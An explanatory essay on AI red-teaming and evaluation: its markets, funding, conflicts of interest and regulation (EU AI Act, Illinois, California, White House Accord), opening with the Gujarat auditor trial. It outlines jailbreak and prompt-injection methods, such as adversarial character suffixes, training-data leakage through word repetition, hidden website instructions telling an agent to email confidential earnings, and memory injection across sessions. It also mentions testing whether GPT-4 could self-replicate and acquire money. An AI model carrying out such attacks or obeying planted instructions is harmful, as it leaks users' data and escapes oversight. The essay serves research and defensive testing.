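In CBEST and DORA tests, the client hires and pays the testers. The best experimental evidence on what happens when someone else hires and pays them comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

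Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors already needed accreditation, which they had to renew every two years, and each team had to have relevant degrees. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and concluded that auditors often skipped some measurements.

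The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor?** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid?** | The plant | A central pool |
| **What was the fee?** | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, and 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
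| **Who checked the readings?** | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of them |

Auditors under the new system knew that someone might repeat their readings, but the colleges visited unannounced, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned the highest fee and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

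Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely showed a reading within it. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

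Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. They held the same certificates under both systems, which is strong evidence that accreditation alone doesn't produce honest reports when the client wants a favourable one.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show each one's effect. They argued that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor could take a higher fee without changing how they audit, and repeat readings would do little if a reputation for leniency still brought in business. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries.

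### How far pollution audits resemble security tests

In ordinary penetration testing, as in audits under Gujarat's old system, the client chooses and pays the inspector, and clients who only need the document push prices below the cost of doing the work properly.

Security testing is much harder to check than waste-pipe sampling, where two teams using the same method on the same pipe should get similar readings. As Meer pointed out, two good security teams can break into the same network by different routes and report different flaws, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either did poor work.

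A regulator could instead plant a known flaw in a copy of the system and see whether the testers report it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether a worker reports it. If scanners would miss the planted flaw, as with one in the retailer's order pages, the regulator could catch testers who had only run a scanner. It would learn less about whether testers could find a much harder flaw.

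The typical failing is also different. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings, whereas a tester with two days may honestly report every flaw they find but not look any further. Paying the tester from a central pool would remove a reason to please the client, but a flat fee would give them no reason to work harder. In Gujarat, the repeat readings and the accuracy bonus gave auditors that reason, but these would be the hardest parts to copy in security.

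Random assignment and central payment would be easier to copy. A regulator could collect a fee from each bank and assign it a tester at random from a list of those qualified to attack that type of system. Duflo and colleagues' results make this worth trying for the largest tests, where regulators already approve the scope and read the reports. The question of who should pay came up again in 2026, in proposals for funding AI evaluators.

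It would probably do less for the small retailer. Gujarat's regulator often penalised plants when it had evidence of violations, and could have their electricity cut off, so a truthful report had consequences. Under the card rules, the retailer still decides how serious each flaw is.

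## AI red-teaming moves from volunteers to companies, 2019–2026

In 2019 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar started an AI red team at Microsoft. Very few people did this work at the time. His team attacked machine-learning systems much as other security staff attacked ordinary software. It imitated skilled adversaries, such as foreign governments, and looked for ways to steal data, alter it or disable a system.

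Siva Kumar recalled in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that those methods failed on large language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that his team had to rebuild its tools. The team also began to imitate what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no special training had found many of the most significant jailbreaks. It now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist.

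Anyone who can type can try to jailbreak a chatbot, whereas a hacker in the 1990s had to understand how Windows NT stored passwords to find flaws in the method. AI companies could therefore recruit testers from other professions, and soon from the general public.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law to test it for harmful behaviour. Most of those the Financial Times interviewed had spent 10 to 40 hours testing and earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people working 40 hours each would have cost OpenAI $200,000. The company got a wide range of expertise for little money, but most of those interviewed had spent no more than about a working week on a model that millions of people would use.

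A small group called ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. It found that the version OpenAI provided, which was not the final one, could not. The group's founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told Time, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop such tests, and that she would be more comfortable pressing for safety from outside.

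ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and renamed itself METR. It had 20 employees when Time visited, and was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Barnes and many other researchers warned that lawmakers and executives were relying on safety tests that did not yet exist.

### What counts as a flaw in a chatbot

In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, spent up to 50 minutes each trying to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave. White House support for the event probably reassured cautious companies, as Hack the Pentagon had done seven years earlier. But participants only had time for quick tricks, so the exercise was better at attracting attention than at finding subtle flaws.

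The next year's event drew nearly 500 people, and even newcomers found vulnerabilities, but its organisers were unhappy with the approach. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises the first "Hackers' Almanack", an early 2025 report on the conference. In the report, Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, argued that public red-teaming of a model "is not possible" because the documentation of what models should do is fragmented and its evaluations are inadequate.

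His complaint makes sense because it is often unclear what a chatbot's developer intends. For example, some developers would allow a story in which a character explains how to rob a bank, and others wouldn't. A tester who doesn't know the developer's policy can't tell whether the story is a flaw.

The organisers of the 2024 event had tried to solve this problem. They ran a bounty on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and asked participants to show where its documentation was wrong or incomplete. A panel from the institute judged the reports and paid for those that justified a change. The documentation gave testers and judges a shared standard, but only for a model whose developer had agreed to be judged against it.

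Cattell's conclusion is too strong for some tests. Nobody needs a policy document to know that a hospital's chatbot should not reveal a stranger's medical records. His argument applies best to disputed content and the everyday behaviour of products, where a company can most easily reject a report by saying the model worked as intended.

The Almanack also called for a system like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has given known software flaws public reference numbers since 1999. An administrator can look up a number and check whether a machine is affected. AI flaws are harder to catalogue this way because the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next. An entry would have to include how often the attack worked and under what conditions.

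### Permission to test, and somewhere to report

Most testers at DEF CON had the companies' permission. Researchers who tried the same attacks at home often lacked it, because AI companies' terms of service commonly banned attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The company could close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Bounty hunters in ordinary software had already won the promise not to sue from many companies.

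A promise not to close researchers' accounts matters more in AI than in older software. The hackers who attacked Windows NT could run it on their own machines, where Microsoft could not cut off their access. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's computers, so the developer can end a researcher's work on a model by closing their account.

A company that sees someone repeatedly ask for help with a biological weapon can't easily tell whether that person is a researcher. If it exempts everyone who claims to be one from suspension, criminals will make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, and giving people whose accounts had been suspended a way to appeal. This would protect academics better than it would protect the hobbyists who found many of the early jailbreaks.

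Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt AI red-teaming from a law against breaking digital locks. In October 2024 the office recommended against the exemption, which left AI companies to decide whether to allow the testing. It did so largely because it thought the companies' terms of service were the real obstacle.

A second paper by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer.

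A central body would help because the same attack can work on several companies' models. In 2023, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, with colleagues, found that adding a string of apparently random characters to a request could get past the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If a researcher reported such an attack through one company's bounty, the other three would not learn of it, and the bounty's rules might forbid the researcher to tell them.

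Many AI researchers had already adopted coordinated disclosure without a central body. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT would leak parts of its training data, including personal details, if a user told it to repeat a word forever. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. AI researchers could copy this kind of delay from computer security, where it had become normal only after years of argument.

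### What the developers' bounties have paid

AI companies now invite some of the research that their terms once discouraged, but only within each bounty's scope. Anthropic published unusually detailed results from tests of filters designed to stop its models from helping people make weapons. It first invited hackers to a private bounty with a top prize of $15,000. Over about two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the filters, and none found a universal jailbreak.

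In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of its jailbreaking challenge to the public, and 339 people took part. Four completed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid those four a total of $55,000. That averages about $162 per participant, but the other 335 received none of it.

The second result shows how much the outcome depended on who attacked the filters and for how long. It doesn't measure the private hunters' skill, because the two groups attacked different versions of the system. But a company that had stopped after 3,000 unsuccessful hours might have been too confident that its filters worked, just as an owner might once have been too confident in a system's security after a tiger team failed to break in.

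### Gray Swan turns a contest into a product

Fredrikson and Kolter's discovery, which became known as the "mother of all jailbreaks", gave them the idea for Gray Swan, which they founded in Pittsburgh. OpenAI became its first customer less than a month after the launch. The company has since worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, it has raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million.

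Gray Swan's best-known service is Arena, a website where people compete to make AI models misbehave. The company designs each contest around particular models and kinds of harm, and often runs it before a model's release. In one contest, participants tried to get medical records and the full lyrics of *Hotel California*. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with Gray Swan on a contest about AI agents, and its American counterpart joined Gray Swan as a co-judge. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, or roughly one in 30, made an agent break its rules. That rate is worrying because an attacker can try thousands of times.

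About 15,000 people used Arena when Forbes wrote about it, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* now claims more than 23,000. These totals probably include many people who rarely take part, as HackerOne's did.

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, is one of the active participants. In almost a year, he took part in more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 each. If each challenge took him half an hour, which is only a guess, he made about $20 an hour. He began for fun and came to believe that the testing mattered. Like many bounty hunters, he could afford to do it because he also had a salaried job.

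Arena isn't Gray Swan's main product. The company uses the testers' attacks to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and responses. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan also offers to measure how much effort it takes to make a model break its rules, and to compare the result with those of rival models.

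Gray Swan can use an attack to train software that it sells to many customers, whereas a report that a bounty platform pays for loses most of its value once the client repairs the flaw. The work that earned Bettridge $10,000 may therefore help to produce income for years, but prize money gives him no share of it. Testers who compete for fun may not mind, but they are also helping to build a tool that could replace them.

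Snowflake, a data company, uses Gray Swan's software to test the AI agents it sells. In one test, the software looks for ways to hide instructions on a website an agent might visit, such as an order to email the company's confidential earnings to an attacker. Snowflake has praised the product, but it also has a financial stake in Gray Swan through its investment arm.

Kolter's position creates a more serious conflict of interest. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the committee that oversees the safety of OpenAI's major releases. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that this committee can halt a release. Developers describe a model's risks and safeguards in a system card, and Forbes counted 11 system cards that mention Gray Swan, including the one for GPT-5. Kolter may therefore have to judge a release partly on evidence from Gray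 Swan, which he co-founded and which OpenAI pays.

This doesn't mean he has favoured either organisation. Both have good reason to want him, since few people know as much about attacks on language models. But leading AI developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue, and losing OpenAI would hurt the company. A person with a conflict of interest usually leaves the room, as the NCC Group director at CREST did during the exam inquiry. OpenAI could have him do the same whenever its committee considers Gray Swan's work.

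### Consultants, subscriptions and evaluators for hire

Older security firms, such as HackerOne and Google Cloud's security consultancy Mandiant, have added AI testing to their services. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026), by two Mandiant consultants, describes the pressure on businesses to release AI features before securing them.

A company with an AI application can also subscribe to software like Shade and run tests itself. This suits AI products because they change often, and the software can repeat its attacks after each change, whereas a consultant's report describes the system only as it was when tested. The software will still miss attacks that differ too much from those it learned from, which gives Gray Swan a reason to keep running contests.

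A handful of specialists test frontier models for their developers. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, a start-up formerly called Pattern Labs, to see how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud.

Governments have used commercial firms too. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, best known for supplying training data to AI developers, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could voluntarily test a model once and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. This would save governments from building their own laboratories. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Meta's rivals then had good reason to hesitate before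 giving Scale AI an unreleased model, even if the testing staff had not changed.

### Investors and donors

Money has reached both the companies and the nonprofits:

| Organisation | What it does | Money |
|---|---|---|
| **Irregular** | Tests frontier models, mainly for security risks | $80 million from investors, announced in September 2025 |
| **Gray Swan** | Runs contests, sells testing and filtering software | $40 million from investors, at a $200 million valuation |
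| **Vals AI** | Measures how well models do industry-specific tasks | $40 million from investors, announced in August 2026 |
| **METR** | Tests frontier models and investigates incidents | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |

The figures for Vals AI and METR come from CNBC (2026), which compared METR's $71 million with its total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The $71 million is about five times as much, but it consists of commitments, which donors may pay over several years. If METR received the money evenly over three years, it would get about $24 million a year, less than twice the 2024 figure.

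Even so, METR's prospects improved quickly. By October 2024 a group of donors called the Audacious Project had helped raise about $17 million for it, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still appealing for donations and said each main area of its work could use about $5 million in 2026. It announced the $71 million on 14 August 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so those promises can't explain the increase.

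METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donors can pay for more, but METR has to hire from the small group of people who understand frontier models, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

The investors in the other three organisations expect a return, which has to come from sales, but frontier evaluation has very few customers. Gray Swan already sells to 20 large ordinary businesses and hopes to sell to many more. Vals AI has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year by building tests for particular industries. If these companies succeed, most of their income may come from application testing, and they may assign their best people to it.

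METR relies on donations rather than sales. CNBC reported that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR discloses that it does accept access to models and free use of them. Its funding removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but it still needs access to developers' models.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report would worry, "Is my business going to dry up?" Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, pointed to less obvious pressures. Even if donations fund the evaluator's employer, an evaluator who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, and one who hopes to work there later may avoid making enemies.

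### Buyers arrive early

Larger security companies began buying AI testing firms soon after the first ones appeared. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would acquire Robust Intelligence, which made software for testing and protecting AI models. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million.

These buyers already sold firewalls and other security products to thousands of businesses. Like McAfee when it bought Foundstone in 2004, they wanted software to add to their range. Most of the firms they bought sold both tests and filters. Selling both is profitable because customers have a reason to buy a filter when a test finds a weakness, but it also gives the seller an incentive to overstate how serious the weakness is.

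The deals were still a small part of the security business. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that the site tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. Some of those 13 may not have involved testing firms.

In March 2026 the AI developer OpenAI joined the buyers, announcing that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose tools let businesses attack their own AI applications to find problems such as data leaks. Promptfoo said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its products. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Promptfoo had raised $23 million and was worth $86 million in July 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents*.

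OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, once the deal closed. This could improve security, because developers are more likely to run a test they already have than to buy one. But those customers will be checking OpenAI's agents with OpenAI's own tests. They may reasonably wonder whether the tests focus more on flaws that the customer caused, such as badly set permissions, than on flaws in the model.

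OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version. Outsiders can read that code and add their own tests, which gives them some protection against a biased selection of tests. @stake's clients had no similar protection, because a consultancy's methods were mostly unwritten.

### The stages that came back, and those that didn't

AI red-teaming has repeated much of the security trade's history, but faster. Hackers were publishing flaws on Bugtraq in 1993, and large companies bought the leading security consultancies eleven years later, in 2004. In AI, about 17 months passed between GPT-4's release and Cisco's acquisition announcement. Fredrikson and Kolter, much like L0pht, went from embarrassing large companies in public to working for them.

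AI red-teaming moved to companies quickly partly because the security industry had already developed bounty platforms, safe harbours, 90-day disclosure deadlines and day rates before ChatGPT. Investors had also seen security companies grow rich and were willing to fund AI red-teaming companies early.

AI testing largely skipped the long fight over full disclosure. People do post jailbreaks online, but no AI developer spent years ignoring its critics as Microsoft had done. OpenAI was hiring outside testers before it released GPT-4. Skipping the fight avoided a lot of hostility and probably led to quicker repairs, but it also left the trade without a public record of testers' skill like Bugtraq. Gray Swan's Arena ranks its competitors, but the company decides what the contests cover and has a commercial interest in keeping the best attacks for its own software.

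AI red-teaming consultancies were also independent for less time than penetration-testing consultancies had been. L0pht's successors mainly sold skilled labour for several years before software companies bought them. Many AI testing firms sold software from the start, so there was less time for a large body of independent testers to form, and some of the best-known firms now belong to companies that sell other products.

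AI evaluators already have an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that they still had no uniform rules and had much less power than the companies they assess.

Donor-funded evaluators such as METR have no close counterpart in commercial penetration testing or bug bounties. The nearest is the Air Force team that broke into Multics, since it also did not need the vendor's money. But the Air Force was a customer of the vendor, Honeywell, and could refuse to buy. METR is not OpenAI's customer and depends on it for access to the models it wants to test.

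## Laws and purchasing checklists that require AI testing, 2023–2026

Most early customers of the AI testing firms bought tests voluntarily. Penetration testing also began that way, and reached many small shops and suppliers only when the payment card companies required annual tests. By December 2026, no AI rule applied that widely. The European Union and three American states had passed laws on testing or auditing AI, but their main requirements apply to the few companies that develop the most capable models, so a bank that puts a chatbot on its website can usually decide for itself whether to have it red-teamed.

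| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties?** | Developers of the most capable models | Large frontier developers | AI auditors, who must register from 2029 | Large frontier developers | The six companies that signed |
| **Who may test or audit?** | The developer or outsiders | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors | The developer | An independent auditor or evaluator |
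| **What do they examine?** | The model, including by attacking it | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Catastrophic risks | Whether the company's controls work |
| **Who sees the result?** | The EU's AI Office | State officials and the public, with redactions | The audited company | State officials and the public | A committee of the company's board |
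| **What does failure cost?** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | An auditor can lose its registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No legal penalty |

Whenever these rules involve an outsider, the company being examined chooses and pays that outsider. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors under the old audit system, which produced many false reports. Banks that undergo threat-led tests also hire their own testers, but a regulator reviews the plan and the report.

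### Europe's duty to attack the model

Of the five laws, only the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. Since August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, have had to evaluate it, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The developer's own staff can do this work. The Act also calls for standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but this standard is vague while experts still disagree about what a good test looks like.

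A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar in safety to one already evaluated or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give evaluators enough time, information and access to the model. The card rules did not guarantee penetration testers any of these, so the code comes closest of all these instruments to specifying a good test.

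Its weak point is the exception for a shortage of evaluators, because few people are qualified to do this work. Developers also choose their own evaluators, but they send their reports to the AI Office, a specialist regulator inside the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. If the AI Office rejects thin reports, a shallow test will no longer be the cheapest way to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how strict it will be.

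### Illinois audits the developer's promises

Illinois enacted its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Similar laws already existed in California (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York (the RAISE Act). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish transparency reports about their models, and send state officials their risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

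California and New York mostly rely on what developers report about themselves. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require one every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification, and compares the Illinois audits to those the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms.

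The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final version, requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which summarises the law as enacted, gives the same core terms.

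These terms are stricter than those the card rules set for penetration testers. But an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, and doesn't have to test the model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

A cautious lawyer would advise AI developers to promise less testing, because they can face penalties for breaking their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will attack every new model for eight weeks, but gives them only six. The auditor may have to report the shortfall, and the state can seek a penalty. Another developer that promises only to have its own staff assess each model, and does so in two days, can get a clean report even though it tested far less.

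Publishing the frameworks should limit this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can read both, and a developer may not want to be known for the weaker one. The audit also makes it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read confidential material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request the report, but the engrossed text lets the developer redact their copy too, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and officials could then be unable to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

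A developer that fails to have an audit can be penalized up to $1 million the first time. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. The developer pays the penalties, so an auditor that does poor work mainly risks its reputation, unless its contract or another law makes it liable.

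### California's register of auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors, but neither requires AI companies to hire an auditor. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 must first register with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor must list any certifications it holds, describe its services in up to 500 words and explain which standards it uses, but it doesn't have to pass an exam. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between its members, but an auditor can register before anyone has checked this. The register therefore gives buyers less information about competence than CREST's exams did. The state must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

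Auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where no standard exists, this requirement has little effect. A more useful rule requires auditors to report which parts of the scope they did not assess and what information or access they lacked. A retailer that bought a two-day penetration test would have learned a lot from such a statement. But the report goes to the audited company, which is not legally required to publish it.

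Lawmakers relaxed one of the bill's rules on independence between drafts, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Someone could therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, so one of the pressures that Koivula and Tlaie described remains.

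Lawmakers also changed the definition of an audit in SB 813, the second law. An earlier draft defined it as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the final version refers to the company's internal controls instead. Finding out whether an AI system is safe requires testing it, but an auditor can examine internal controls by reading documents and interviewing staff, much as an accountant does for a SOC 2 report.

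Accountants are well placed to sell this kind of audit. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and most of its rules on reports. Those standards are older and more detailed than any that AI evaluators have agreed on, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption, but they don't cover how to find a jailbreak.

SB 813 creates a more select group, called independent verification organisations. By 2028 a state agency must decide how to designate them. It must consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and proposed test methods, and review its criteria regularly. If the agency employs people who can judge test methods, a designation could give buyers more information than the register does. Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote the law, which his office calls a "voluntary flexible framework", and no developer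 has to hire one of these organisations.

The first version gave developers a much stronger reason to do so. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer whose model had been certified by an approved private body would have been immune from civil claims over harm the model caused. Another draft would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

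Immunity would have created a large market for certificates, but probably a poor one, because a developer gains nothing by paying for a demanding test if any approved certificate gives full protection. Under the final version, an injured person's lawyer can call an expert to explain how little the auditor did, so a thorough audit is worth more in court than a shallow one. However, this change may also lead fewer developers to get audited.

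### An accord without an agreed test

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

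The signatories agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the work. The agreement names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards the company is supposed to meet.

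Each company can also decide what kind of outsider to hire. OpenAI counts its agreements with four research groups, including METR, towards its commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another signatory could hire an accounting firm to review its paperwork and count that too. Accounting firms have noticed the opportunity, and EY published advice for company boards within weeks of the signing, in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

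Some auditors want the government to regulate them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN argued that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. This is Akerlof's problem from the seller's side. Both firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, and Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance. The warning could still be right despite this commercial interest, since thorough penetration testers had the same reason to complain about two-day tests.

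The government could also examine models itself. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Government testers don't work for developers, so they have less reason to please them, but a month is a short time to test a model thoroughly.

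The signatories accept that lawmakers may later turn the Accord into law. If Congress did so, Illinois could let developers follow the federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal audits were at least substantially equivalent. A federal law that let each company hire any auditor to do any kind of review would probably not qualify.

### What business customers ask for

These laws do not require a company that sells an AI customer-service agent to pass a yearly audit, but its customers can demand evidence of testing before they sign a contract. Many already send suppliers a security questionnaire. Asking "Do you red-team your AI products?" has the same weakness as asking about yearly penetration tests, because a supplier that only ran an automated tool overnight can answer yes.

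Some suppliers will offer an ISO 42001 certificate instead. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a certification body checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. A certificate can help show whether someone is responsible for AI risks and tracks them. It doesn't show that a skilled person spent any particular amount of time attacking the product the customer is buying, and the supplier chooses both the certifier and any testers.

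Contracts could still spread AI testing more widely than any of the new laws, as they spread penetration testing under the payment card rules. But AI has no single requirement that every business must pass on to its suppliers, so testing demands will vary between customers. A large bank can employ someone to read test reports and reject bad ones, while a small customer is more likely to accept the certificate.

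### OWASP's warning signs

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, published a guide in 2026 for companies that want to buy AI red-teaming. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP advises buyers to be wary of vendors who present stock libraries of jailbreaks as original work, or who promise one-click testing or complete coverage. It also warns about vendors who examine only what a model writes when the product can take actions, such as sending emails or changing records.

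A stock library is a collection of attacks that have worked on other models. Running one is a sensible first step, like scanning a network for known flaws, but a vendor misleads the buyer if it does only this and charges for original research. The buyer will struggle to tell the difference because both kinds of test can produce a long list of attempted attacks.

Testers can't try every sentence a user might type, and a chatbot can respond differently to the same sentence on another day. In a summary of a workshop with researchers, officials and companies, CSET (2025) recommends treating a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions.

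Repetition matters for the same reason. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in 20 and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Attempts with the same jailbreak | Chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

A vendor that runs 500 stock jailbreaks once each can truthfully report 500 attacks, but will probably miss an attack that works only some of the time. An attacker can keep trying it until it works. OWASP therefore wants vendors to repeat their attacks, explain how they calculate severity and make their results reproducible. A buyer can't check any of this from a report that gives only a "safety score" of 92 out of 100.

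The guide also describes what good vendors do. They hold long conversations with the system, because some attacks build up over many messages, and they write new attacks for the customer's product. They have a person check every serious finding. If the product remembers earlier conversations, they test whether an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in another. If it uses other software, they test whether an ordinary user can trick it into using tools meant for administrators.

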